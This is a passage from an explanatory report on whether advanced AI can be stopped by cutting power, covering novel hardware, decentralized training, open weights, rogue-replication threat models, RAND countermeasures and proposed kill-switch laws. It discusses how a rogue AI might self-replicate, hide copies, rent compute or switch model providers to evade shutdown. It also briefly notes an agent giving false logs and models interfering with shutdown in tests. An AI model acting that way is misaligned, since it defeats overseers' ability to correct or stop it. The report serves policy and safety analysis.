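The grid of adjustable resistors described earlier multiplies using weights stored in the resistors themselves, and it keeps those weights without power if the resistors are non-volatile. In a common kind of *memristor*, a voltage pulse moves oxygen within a thin insulating layer to form a conducting thread, and an opposite pulse breaks the thread. A phase-change cell works like the optical weights described earlier, except that its two states differ in how well they conduct electricity. Both devices can also hold intermediate states, so one cell can store a range of values.

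*An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* describes a 2023 IBM chip with 34 large arrays of phase-change cells. A speech-recognition network with 45 million weights needed more than 140 million cells on five of these chips. At that number of weights per chip, the example model would need about 111,000 chips. IBM's HERMES chip, also from 2023, has about 16 million cells. According to *Resistive Switching Devices for Neuromorphic Computing*, HERMES performs 63.1 trillion operations a second at 9.76 TOPS/W, compared with 2.8 to 5.65 TOPS/W for an H200.

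Engineers are now designing such hardware for language models. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026) proposes storing an entire language model in resistive cells with about 256 levels each, or one byte per cell. Nobody has built it, and cells that precise are hard to make. *Data-In-situ Computing with One-Pixel-Multiple-Memristor Architecture for Neuromorphic Sequential Vision* reports on working hardware that allowed errors of up to 6% of the range it used for weights, which leaves room for only eight or nine distinct levels. Its designers chose that tolerance partly to make writing the weights faster, so it is not the limit of the technology.

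*CHIPSMORE* (2026) proposes a chip that would keep only part of a model through a power cut. The chip stores the base model's weights in non-volatile cells and the small set of extra weights that adapts the model to a particular job in volatile memory. In the scenario where a firm adapts a licensed model for cyber operations, a power cut would erase the adaptation from the chip and leave the general-purpose model. The firm would probably also have a copy of the adaptation on disk.

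Keeping a weight without power is not the same as keeping it accurately. The conductance G of a phase-change cell falls with time t according to:

G(t) = G(t₀) × (t/t₀)^(−ν)

Here t₀ is the time of the first measurement after programming, and ν depends on the cell and its material. If ν is 0.05, the cell loses about 11% of its conductance each time its age grows tenfold. In *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory* (2020), Joshi, Le Gallo and colleagues ran an image classifier on such cells and corrected for much of this drift. The 2019 preprint reports that without correction, accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing, within about 1,000 seconds. The cells keep drifting while the power is off, so a chip that has been off for months may need recalibrating, or rewriting from a digital copy, before it works properly.

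After a short outage, though, a server built from these chips would not have to reload a terabyte of weights, so cutting the power would be much closer to pausing the system. Other non-volatile weights behave similarly. *High-speed and energy-efficient non-volatile silicon photonic memory based on heterogeneously integrated memresonator* (Tossoun, Liang and colleagues, 2024) describes optical ones that were monitored for 12 hours. To destroy the weights, someone would have to overwrite the cells or break the chip.

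### Computers that restart by themselves

Some small computers have no battery and lose power many times a minute. Engineers call them *intermittent* computers and use them for sensors in places where changing a battery would be difficult. They collect energy from light, radio waves or movement and store it in a capacitor. A typical design works in a loop:

1. The capacitor charges until its voltage reaches an upper threshold, and the processor starts.
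2. The processor loads its saved state from non-volatile memory and continues the program.
3. When the voltage drops to a lower threshold, the processor saves its state again.
4. The processor stops, and the capacitor recharges.

The energy available in each cycle is ½C(V₁² − V₂²), where C is the capacitance and V₁ and V₂ are the upper and lower voltage thresholds. A 100-microfarad capacitor that falls from 3 volts to 1.8 volts supplies 0.29 millijoules, which runs a 2-milliwatt processor for about a seventh of a second. Other designs save their results after each small piece of work, so they don't have to detect the falling voltage.

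In 2019, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used this approach to run small neural networks, including one that recognized handwritten digits, on a chip powered by radio waves. The chip had 256 kilobytes of non-volatile memory, about one four-millionth of the memory required to store the example model's weights. A year later, a team from Delft University of Technology and Northwestern University built a handheld game console powered by sunlight and button presses. If it lost power mid-game, it resumed at the same point once power returned.

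Premise 4 is false for these intermittent computers because they are designed to resume without human help. To stop one permanently, someone has to block its energy source, erase its memory or take the device away. But an intermittent computer could not run anything like an advanced AI. Eight H200s at full draw use 112 joules in the 20 milliseconds the example model has for each token. A device collecting one milliwatt would need 31 hours to gather that much energy.

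The restart loop would be more worrying in larger hardware. A server with solar panels, no batteries and a model's weights on disk could start every morning and stop every evening, if its owner had set it to turn on whenever it had power. Cutting its grid connection would not stop it, and nightfall would only pause its work until morning.

### Quantum processors

Quantum processors lose their quantum state almost immediately when the power is cut. Their basic units, called qubits, can be in a combination of 0 and 1, and almost any outside disturbance destroys that combination. The qubits in Google's 105-qubit Willow chip, announced in December 2024, keep their state for up to about 100 microseconds. Error correction can preserve information for longer, but it needs power to keep measuring and correcting the qubits.

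Superconducting chips like Willow also have to be kept at about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero. If the refrigerator stops, the chip warms up, and cooling it again usually takes a day or more. Some other quantum computers hold single charged atoms in an electric field, and the atoms escape when the field disappears.

A quantum AI could be restarted after a power cut, because its program and any trained settings are stored on an ordinary computer, which can copy them perfectly and run them again once the refrigerator is cold. The calculation in progress would be lost and have to be repeated, since an unknown quantum state cannot be copied exactly (the no-cloning theorem). The question is still distant, because nobody has run a large language model on a quantum processor, and loading a terabyte of ordinary data into one is an unsolved problem.

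### Mortal and immortal computation

In 2022, Geoffrey Hinton drew attention to a type of computer that could not be restarted on new hardware. Digital computers, by contrast, follow the same instructions in the same way, so a weight file from a broken machine works on its replacement. Hinton calls the knowledge in such a file "immortal". *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (Hinton, 2023) explains that digital computers need a lot of energy and precise manufacturing to make this possible.

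The alternative is cheap, low-power analog hardware in which every device is slightly different. These differences would not matter if each device learned to use its own quirks, but its weights would then be useful only on that device. The computation would therefore be mortal. Hinton writes in the 2022 paper that "it dies with the hardware" (quoted in Kleiner 2024, *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*).

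*인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가*, an article on the South Korean news site OhmyNews, disputes the immortal half of this distinction. It points out that copies of a model on different hardware often don't compute exactly the same thing, because chips and their software round numbers differently. This is true, but the copies still have identical weights and nearly identical abilities, so stopping one copy of a dangerous AI leaves the others about as dangerous.

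In *Mortal Computation*, Ororbia and Friston (2023) expanded Hinton's idea into a much broader theory. They say that giving up the ability to copy programs would save much of the energy computers use to move data between processor and memory. They also require more of a mortal computer than Hinton does. Its hardware and software must be designed together, and it must have a physical boundary, regulate its own condition, learn and adapt its structure, and act to keep itself going.

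In the 1950s the British researcher Gordon Pask put electrodes into a dish of metal salts and passed current between them. Iron threads grew along the paths the current took, and rewards could make them respond to new kinds of signal. A thread that carried no current dissolved back into the liquid. But the longer a network of threads had been stable, the more slowly it broke down and the faster it regrew when the current returned. After a power cut, such a machine could therefore lose its knowledge gradually, at a rate that depends on its history, so its memory is neither volatile nor non-volatile.

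Ororbia and Friston believe that mortal computing may be necessary for human-like AI. The evidence for this is weak. Their examples include fungi, neuron cultures and a machine from the 1940s that kept its own electrical settings stable, and none of them does anything close to what current language models can do. If they are right, a mortal AI would be hard to copy, which supports the unplugging argument, but it would also be designed to resist ending, which weakens that argument.

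### How portable analog weights are

Ororbia and Friston also use a memristor grid to illustrate mortal computing, but most such grids run weights that came from a digital computer. In the 2026 hardware with the 6% tolerance, a program on an ordinary computer wrote all 464 weights into the memristors. If the hardware broke, the program could write the same weights into a replacement.

Developers can also prepare a network for hardware it has never run on. In *hardware-aware training*, they add simulated noise and errors to the network as it trains, so that it doesn't depend on exact weights. Joshi and colleagues used this method to transfer digitally trained weights to phase-change cells with no appreciable loss of accuracy. *Toward Software-Equivalent Accuracy on Transformer-Based Deep Neural Networks With Analog Memory Devices* (Spoon, Tsai and colleagues, 2021) describes a path to doing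 the same for the language model BERT, although attention still had to be computed digitally. IBM's speech-recognition network did not need the extra training.

Weights that a device learned by itself are harder to move. *Hafnium-Based Ferroelectric Post-Moore Electronics* describes a memristor chip whose accuracy on handwritten digits rose from 8.4% to 92.3% as it adjusted its own weights. These weights have no digital original, but somebody could make a digital copy by applying a small voltage to each row of the grid and measuring the currents. Chips often already have circuits for this, which are used to check that weights were written correctly. The copy might do worse on another chip, since some of the learned weights may compensate for faults that only the first chip has, but a short period of further training might fix this.

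Some analog designs avoid fine-grained weights. The design in *Large-scale crossbar arrays based on three-terminal MoS2 memtransistors* limits each weight to 0 or 1, because intermediate values are hard to write and easy to misread. Weights like these are as easy to copy as a digital file.

Kleiner notes that Hinton's idea of mortal computation can be read in two ways. It could mean an ordinary computation that nobody outside the device fully knows, or one that uses physical properties no conventional program could capture. The first reading fits the hardware described here better. On that reading, a computation is mortal because current instruments can't measure the device well enough to copy it, so better measurement would make more devices copyable.

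### Whether the hardest systems to unplug are the easiest to end

Mortal computation suggests a hopeful argument about the substrates that cutting electrical power affects least:

1. The less a substrate depends on an electrical supply, the more its knowledge is tied to one physical device.
2. Nobody can copy knowledge that is tied to one device.
3. If there is no copy, destroying the device ends the system for good.

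If all three steps hold, an AI that can't be unplugged would be easier to shut down permanently than one that can, though harder to pause briefly. The table compares the main cases.

| Hardware | After electrical power ends | Could it resume without people? | Can somebody copy what it learned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU server | Stops, but disks keep the weights | Yes, if set to | Perfectly |
| Phase-change or memristor chip, weights from a file | Stops, but cells keep the weights | Yes, if set to | Yes, from the file |
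| Memristor chip that trained itself | Stops, but cells keep the weights | Yes, if set to | Partly, by measuring the cells |
| Intermittent computer | Has no supply to cut | Yes, by design | Perfectly |
| Quantum processor | Loses its state almost at once | Possibly, once cold again | Yes, from its control computer |
| Neuron culture | Cells survive for a time without life support | Unlikely | No |
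| DNA network, weights from a file | Keeps reacting | It may never have stopped | Yes, from the recipe |

Neuron cultures fit the argument best, and DNA networks that learn in the test tube fit it fairly well too.

The first step fails for the other DNA networks and for intermittent computers. Both can work without an electrical supply, yet a file can describe all their learned information. How a system learned determines whether it is hard to copy, and this need not depend on its energy source. Neurons fit the pattern because living cells happen to have both their own fuel and synapses that nobody can measure.

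The second step is true of a device's weights but not of its abilities. Hinton (2022) recommends *distillation*, in which a new network learns to imitate the old one's answers. The copy is approximate and takes time to make, but making it requires no access to the weights, so distillation could turn a mortal system into an immortal one. The original must be running to produce the answers, so stopping a mortal AI early would do more good than stopping a digital one early, unless somebody had already saved enough of the mortal AI's answers to train a replacement.

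The third step is sound, but it concerns destroying the device rather than cutting its power. A memristor chip that trained itself may hold the only copy of what it learned, and it will still hold most of it when the electricity returns. To end such a system, people have to reach the chip and erase or break it. They would need to be sure of that decision, because nobody could restore the system afterward.

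## AI that runs on many machines at once

A model stored as a file can run on any number of machines, unlike a memristor chip that trained itself. Premise 5, that no copy is running elsewhere, is therefore much less safe to assume for digital AI. People call an AI "distributed" in at least four situations, which differ greatly in how many places would have to lose power to stop it.

| Arrangement | Places that must lose power | Who has a list of them |
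|---|---|---|
| One model split across chips in a building | One | The operator |
| A service replicated across regions | Every data center that runs it | The company and its cloud providers |
| One training run spread over distant sites | One site or all of them, depending on the method | The company, or possibly nobody if volunteers can join |
| Independent copies with different owners | Every place with a copy | Nobody |

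Splitting a copy of a model across chips makes that copy easier to stop. The example model needs eight H200s, each holding about an eighth of the weights, so the whole copy stops if any one of them loses power.

A replicated service is harder to stop because each region runs complete copies, and software sends a user's request to whichever copy is working. Vox points out that models like Claude and ChatGPT already run across multiple data centers. Cutting the power in one region would only move its traffic to the others, but the company knows where all its copies are and can shut them down with software. It would lose track of copies only if the AI copied itself to servers that nobody is watching. Vox has this case in mind when it suggests that killing a rogue AI might require killing large parts of the internet.

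A single copy could also be split between cities, but it would be slow. Suppose seven machines each hold a seventh of the example model's layers, and a message between two of them takes 50 milliseconds. Each token needs seven messages, or 350 milliseconds, so the model would produce about 3 tokens a second instead of 50. That might be fast enough for an agent with a long task, but the copy would stop if any of the seven machines lost power and had no replacement.

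### One training run at many sites

Chips need to communicate even more during training. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that the chips update one another several times a second as the weights change, so developers usually put them all in one building. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes these large sites as an attractive means of governing AI because they are easy to detect and belong to a few companies.

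Getting several gigawatts in one place is hard, though, so companies have begun to spread training out. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested a similar strategy with two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

Epoch AI also analyzed a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run spread across 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with spare capacity. About 4,800 kilometers of optical fiber would connect them. Each site would process its share of a batch of text in about five seconds and then exchange results with the others in 220 milliseconds. Training would take at most 5% longer than at a single site, and the network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centers.

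Such a run would be easy to find because each site would draw at least 300 megawatts. It would also be easy to interrupt because no site could finish a step without results from all the others. Disconnecting one of the 23 sites would stall the run until engineers reconfigured it, but every site would still have the unfinished model's weights.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from a Google team, describes a method without this weakness. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model and never waits for the others. A central synchronizer merges updates from the working groups, and a group that has failed can catch up later. The team simulated 2.4 million chips that each failed once a year on average, so one failed about every 13 seconds. Ordinary training spent 18% of the available chip time on useful work, while a system with 16 groups spent 86%.

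The team simulated the failures, and its real experiments used thousands of chips, not millions. The team wanted to keep broken hardware from delaying training, but a system that tolerates broken hardware also tolerates a deliberate power cut at one site. To stop all training, people would have to cut power to all 16 groups. Cutting off only the synchronizer would leave each group training its own copy.

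### Training over the internet

The Google method grew out of research on training over slow connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) shows how slow home connections are for this purpose. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, needed about 235,000 updates. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, exchanging one update would take:

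2 × 671 billion weights × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days

All the updates together would take about 5,000 years. In 2023, Google researchers published a method called DiLoCo that lets sites work alone for much longer:

1. Every site starts with the same weights, θ.
2. Each site trains on its own data for a fixed number of steps without contacting the others. Site *m* ends up with the weights θₘ.
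3. Each site calculates how far its weights have moved, Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
4. The sites exchange these differences and average them to get Δ.
5. Every site moves its starting weights by the average, in the simplest version to θ − αΔ, where α sets the size of the move. Then the cycle repeats.

The researchers found that sites could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, which cuts the traffic 500-fold.

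Later methods also make each exchange smaller. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) divide most of the differences into blocks of 4,096 numbers and send only the 64 largest from each block. Each number sent takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block shrinks from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of about 146. The sites record what they leave out and add it to later exchanges. They exchanged results every 30 steps, which cuts the data by another factor of 30, for a total saving of about 4,400 times. With that saving, Epoch AI's 5,000 years would shrink to a little over one year.

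Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, split the model instead of copying it. Their system has seven stages, and each volunteer's machine holds the weights for only one. This lets people contribute gaming GPUs that are far too small to hold the whole model. The system compresses the signals between stages about a hundredfold.

| Run | Weights | Tokens of training text | Participants | Reported efficiency |
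|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 at a time, by approval | Computing 82% of the time |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | By approval | Not given |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 17 at a time on average, open to anyone | Computing 94.5% of the time |
| Pluralis-8B (2026, using Agora) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 330 machines over 40 days, open to anyone | 63% of a central cluster's output per unit of computing power |

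The efficiency figures measure different things. Covenant's 94.5% is the share of time spent computing, with 70 seconds of communication after every 20 minutes of computing. It doesn't measure how much the model learned, for which test results are better evidence. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, slightly more than the 65.6% of Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained conventionally in 2023. Consilience scored 24.2%, no better than guessing among four answers.

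These runs would be hard to detect from their electricity use. Each Covenant participant needed at least eight B200 GPUs, which together draw up to 8 kilowatts. Seventeen sets of eight would use about as much electricity as a hundred American homes, spread over as many as 17 places.

Cutting off a few participants would not have stopped either of the 2026 runs. Machines joined the Pluralis run 669 times and left it 607 times, about 15 departures a day, and training continued. In smaller experiments, Avraham and colleagues found that training got worse only when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in the averaging, and that it recovered once the system dropped the failed ones.

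But both runs relied on a few central services. In Agora, a single program called the Authorizer admits every machine and assigns it to a stage. Covenant's participants exchanged their results through Cloudflare's online storage, and a validator decided whose work to include. Stopping one of these services would probably have interrupted the run sooner than tracking down every machine.

The two designs also differ in what remains after a run is interrupted. Each Covenant participant had the whole model, so an interruption would have left about 17 complete copies with different owners. Agora's volunteers each had only parts of it, but Pluralis Research, the company behind the run, hosted services that saved checkpoints.

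### How far internet training can grow

Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so training Covenant-72B took roughly 5 × 10²³ operations (6 × 72 billion weights × 1.1 trillion tokens). Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, the largest run it knew of in 2025, took about a thousand times as many.

Epoch AI thinks that training a frontier model over the internet is technically feasible, but DiLoCo becomes less efficient as sites are added. Going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the computing power. If each further eightfold increase reduced efficiency by the same proportion, training across 10,000 sites would still be possible, but it would take about six times as much computation as a single cluster for the same result.

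The main obstacle to training AI over the internet is finding enough hardware. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, simulated proteins on people's own computers. At its peak, it could have trained a model on the scale of GPT-4 in 100 days. Bitcoin's network contains about $30 billion of equipment, and AI hardware bought for the same amount could train a frontier model. From these cases, Epoch AI concludes that internet training networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000.

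The computing power used to train AI models over the internet has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training runs. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI considers this unlikely before 2030. It still expects internet training to produce models not far behind the frontier, because hardware and training methods keep improving. Governments that regulate AI through large data centers would have no control over those models.

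### Copies that anyone can download

Ordinary downloads are a bigger threat to premise 5 than distributed training. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, and anyone can copy them. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models matched the abilities of the best closed ones after about three months on average. The lag changes with each release and depends on the tests used. A few months earlier, Epoch AI had estimated that models small enough to run on a single gaming GPU trailed the frontier by a year or less, though small models often do better on tests than in practice.

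The hardware these models need ranges from a home computer to a couple of servers.

| Open-weight model | Total weights | Hardware that can run it | Maximum power of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (2025) | 21 billion | A home computer with 16 gigabytes of fast memory | A few hundred watts |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (2025) | 117 billion | One data center accelerator | About 700 watts |
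| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | One H200, at one byte per weight | 700 watts |
| Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | 8 to 16 H200s | 5.6 to 11.2 kilowatts |

Kimi K2 is nearly the same size as the example model, but its developer has already published the weights, so no one needs to copy a terabyte out of a guarded data center to obtain it. Websites that host open weights count downloads, but those counts don't show how many copies are running or where.

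If "copy" means the same weights, premise 5 is false for an open-weight model, but it may still be true of a particular agent. A copy of Kimi K2 helping a student with homework in another city hasn't broken into anything and has no record of what a dangerous agent was doing. If the dangerous agent's record exists on only one server, cutting the power there ends its activity, but somebody else could use the same weights to start another agent with the same goal.

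### Agents that use another company's model

An agent doesn't need a model on the machine it runs on. The program that controls the agent, keeps its record and carries out its actions may be about a megabyte, a millionth the size of the example model. The program can run on an ordinary laptop and send each request over the internet to a model in another company's data center.

Cutting the laptop's power stops the program but not the model, which keeps serving other customers. If the data center loses power instead, the model stops, but the program may be able to switch to another provider's model, because many companies offer models through similar interfaces. Developers switch between them during ordinary outages. The agent might become more or less capable after a switch, but it could still have its goal and its record.

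Running a copy of an agent like this elsewhere requires only a small program and an account with a provider. But the provider charges for every request and can close the account, so revoking access is a better way to stop the agent than cutting power. This works only if the provider notices the problem, and other providers may need to close accounts too.

### Whether a rogue AI could keep itself running

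People chose to make all the copies described so far. An AI that spreads without permission and obtains what it needs to keep running would threaten premise 5 in a different way. In 2024, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, in which Clymer, Wijk and Barnes considered whether such an AI could get money and computing power and avoid being shut down. They found no decisive barrier to it making large numbers of copies of itself, and thought the authorities might struggle to find copies that were scattered.

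This argument was about what is plausible, and later tests have made part of it more convincing. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that success rates on its tests of skills needed for self-replication rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. But the tests took place in controlled environments, where a model did not have to keep running for months while people looked for it.

Skeptics of rogue replication point to cost, maintenance and detection. If renting an H200 costs $3 an hour, the eight that the example model needs would cost about $210,000 a year. An AI capable enough to be dangerous might be able to earn that, especially since one server can work on many tasks at once. A thousand such servers would cost $210 million a year, and a customer of that size would attract attention.

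Hardware also breaks. At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 training run, a group of eight accelerators would be interrupted about once every eight months. Such failures are a serious problem for an AI that has to run for years without human help, but not for one that rents its servers, because the owner repairs them.

The AI's greatest difficulty is probably avoiding detection. Running a large model on someone else's hardware slows down the owner's work and raises the electricity bill. A terabyte takes about 20 hours to send at 110 megabits per second, the upload limit Lidin and colleagues used to measure Covenant's efficiency. The AI would also compete with security teams that have far more computing power.

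These doubts are strongest for many large models, and weaker for a few copies or for a model that fits on one accelerator. One hidden copy is enough to make premise 5 false, but the harm it could do would depend on what it could reach and how long it stayed hidden.

### Measures for a system that has already spread

In an exercise that RAND ran four times, participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had spread so far. The scenario assumed that spread from the start, so the exercise isn't evidence that such spread is likely.

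RAND's Michael Vermeer told Vox that "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" when they discuss such scenarios. His paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), examines three responses that might work worldwide and that the United States could take quickly and alone. It leaves out cutting power to data centers because that is a local measure, so his pessimism about global options is consistent with his view that a local cutoff is technically trivial.

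**Electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the Earth produces a brief, intense electric field on the ground. The field creates voltages in wires and other conductors, which can damage the electronics connected to them. At the peak strength of 50,000 volts per meter, a one-centimeter wire picks up:

50,000 volts per meter × 0.01 meters = 500 volts

That may be enough to destroy a small component. But a windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold, and modern electronics often have some protection against voltage spikes. Vermeer concludes that nobody can know how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

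A single explosion affects more than a million square kilometers, but the field exceeds 75% of its peak over only about 100,000. Covering the contiguous United States, about 8 million square kilometers, at that strength would take about 80 explosions. Vermeer estimates 50 to 100. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover.

Even if there were enough weapons, the pulse would have to harm the AI more than it harmed people's ability to fight it. Other nuclear powers would also have to believe they were not under attack. The power grid may be easier to damage than servers inside a shielded building because of its long lines, so the pulse could leave a region's homes without electricity while its data centers run on generators.

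A pulse would probably affect optical processors much as it affects servers, because their lasers, detectors and memory are electronic, although it wouldn't disturb light in a glass or silicon channel. The electronics around a neuron culture would be just as vulnerable. The cells might survive such a short pulse, but they would lose their input and output, as in a power cut. A DNA circuit in a tube has no wires, so it would probably keep reacting.

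Vermeer considers three ways to shut down the internet: disrupting the system that routes traffic between networks, disrupting the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and physically disconnecting the places where networks meet. Many companies share control of routing, and most of the important ones are probably outside the United States. The name system looks easier to stop because nine of the twelve organizations that run its central servers are headquartered in the United States. But it exists mainly for people's convenience, and a capable AI may not need it.

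Physical disconnection would be the most thorough option, but there are more than a thousand internet exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and the most important groups of cables would disrupt a significant majority of traffic. The rest could still get through on private networks and satellites.

An internet shutdown would interrupt a training run like Covenant's and cut off agents that depend on a distant model, but it would not stop a model running on a single server. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containing an AI from neutralizing it, and warns that lifting the containment too early would bring back the original problem. Dormant copies could resume once the network returned, so people would have to search for them before then, without the internet.

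Vermeer's third option is to release other AI programs against the rogue AI. One kind, which he calls "digital vermin", would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. Another kind would find the rogue AI's copies and remove them. Neither exists, and both could also get out of control. A program restricted enough to be safe might be too weak to stop the rogue AI.

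Vermeer still considers this option more likely to work than the other two. A rogue AI might have to gather computing power from many scattered and defended devices, while a government could give its own AI entire data centers. Those data centers would need electricity and a working network, so Vermeer suggests trying AI tools first, then an internet shutdown, and the electromagnetic pulse only as a last resort.

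## Who can order a power cut, and what it costs

A government trying to stop a rogue AI would probably start with the building it runs in, long before considering shutting down the internet. But Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and legally cut a data center's power. Premise 6 is that those able to cut the power will do so in time, and for now those are mostly the companies that own the equipment.

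Congress wrote the existing emergency powers over electricity to deal with shortages and attacks on the grid. Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, for example, the Secretary of Energy can order companies to generate or deliver electricity, which is nearly the opposite of cutting a customer off. Senate Bill 6 in Texas provides for disconnecting large sites, but only to protect the grid.

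Colgan and colleagues think a court order would be the realistic route if a company refused to act. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, sometimes without hearing the other side. But someone first has to bring a case, show that waiting would cause irreparable harm, and name the company that runs the hardware. In their scenario of an agent that breaks into hospitals and utilities, the agent gives its owner false logs, so collecting evidence could take days. A court order could at least apply to the data center's operator, who can also shut off the backup power.

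### Proposed shutdown laws

The most detailed proposal in Congress is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on July 23. It would require large AI companies to be able to stop a system's inference, cut off users' access to it and shut it down. The bill doesn't mention electricity, so a company could comply entirely through software.

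The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind of incident is unintended behavior that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. The Secretary could also act before a disaster, because the definition includes an AI that hides its actions from a monitoring system, pursues a goal its developer did not intend, or interferes with a lawful shutdown. Some models have already interfered with software shutdown in tests.

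The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Disobeying could cost it up to $20 million a day. For the smallest company the bill covers, with $500 million in annual revenue from its AI, that is about 15 times its daily revenue from AI. A company with $40 billion in revenue earns $110 million a day and might prefer to pay, although the government could also take it to court.

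Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave the decision to the companies. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Kennedy asked the Senate on September 16 to fast-track the bill, which required every senator's consent. Rand Paul objected that such a broad rule might force doctors to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions. The bill would ensure that a switch exists, but it would leave control with the companies, which RAND's Michael Vermeer thinks have the wrong incentives to use it.

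California has proposed going further. On September 18, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order giving officials and outside experts until November 16 to recommend changes to the law. It did not require anyone to install a kill switch, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) explains. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes the resulting proposal, which would let state officials halt a model on "compelling evidence" of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. Their order would take effect before a court reviewed it, but they would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed.

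According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, these recommendations would require companies to work with their cloud providers to plan for a shutdown. The plans would cover stopping training, disabling agents and restricting access. Cloud providers control the machines and may be able to act when the developer can't. Al Bayan adds that the California report concedes how hard it would be to disable models already running on independent servers.

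Newsom had vetoed a similar duty in 2024. That bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of their largest models. It would also have required operators of big computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines a customer was using, which comes closer to a power cutoff than the House bill does. Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security.

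Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that whoever oversees a "high-risk" system, such as one that screens job applicants, be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Suddenly cutting power to an AI that controls machinery might not meet that standard.

| Measure | Who must be able to stop the AI | Who decides to stop it | Status in late 2026 |
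|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies with at least $500 million in revenue from large AI systems they offer to others | The company or the Secretary of Homeland Security | Not passed |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Companies that sell advanced models | The company | Blocked from fast passage |
| California recommendations | Large developers | The company or, if it fails to act, state officials | Need legislation |
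| SB 1047 | Developers of the largest models, and cluster operators | Mainly those companies | Vetoed in 2024 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | The people overseeing the system | Law, but the EU has postponed this duty to December 2027 or later |

None of the American proposals had become law by late November. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reports that Newsom had draft legislation ready and wanted it passed before he left office. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that legislators could introduce new bills when they returned on December 7. In September, Semafor found growing support in Washington for a different bill by Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune. Cruz said it would address catastrophic biological and nuclear risks, so it may not include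 a power to order a shutdown.

### Which systems the rules would reach

The House bill covers AI systems whose developers used computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices. At $3 an hour for an H200, that pays for 33 million hours. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a realistic rate during training, the total is:

33 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 400 trillion operations ≈ 5 × 10²⁵ operations

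The example model uses 50 billion weights per token. At six operations per weight for each token, training it on 20 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10²⁴ operations and cost about $12.5 million.

| Rule | Threshold | Example model's training as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | $100 million of computing | 13% |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 10²⁶ operations | 6% |
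| EU AI Act, for models with "systemic risk" | 10²⁵ operations | 60% |

A model with a trillion weights could therefore fall below all three thresholds. It might cross one if regulators count failed experiments and further training. The EU can also add a model to its list for other reasons, and the Secretary would update the House bill's definitions every year. Without such updates, a threshold in dollars covers fewer models as computing gets cheaper. If the price of an operation halved, the House bill's threshold would rise to about 10²⁶ operations.

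The revenue condition excludes more companies. In the scenario from Colgan and colleagues, the mid-sized firm that runs the dangerous agent probably earns far less than $500 million from it. The model's developer may be large enough for the bill to cover, but it doesn't control the firm's copy.

Unusual hardware makes the thresholds harder to apply. SB 53 counts "integer or floating-point operations," which are steps in digital arithmetic. An optical processor can multiply two quantities by passing light through a darkened cell, without performing either kind of operation. Engineers already rate these processors in equivalent operations, so a regulator could do the same. Nobody has agreed on what would count as one operation in a dish of neurons. A threshold in dollars avoids this problem, but the House bill uses the market price of cloud computing, and it is unclear how that would apply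 to a lab-grown culture.

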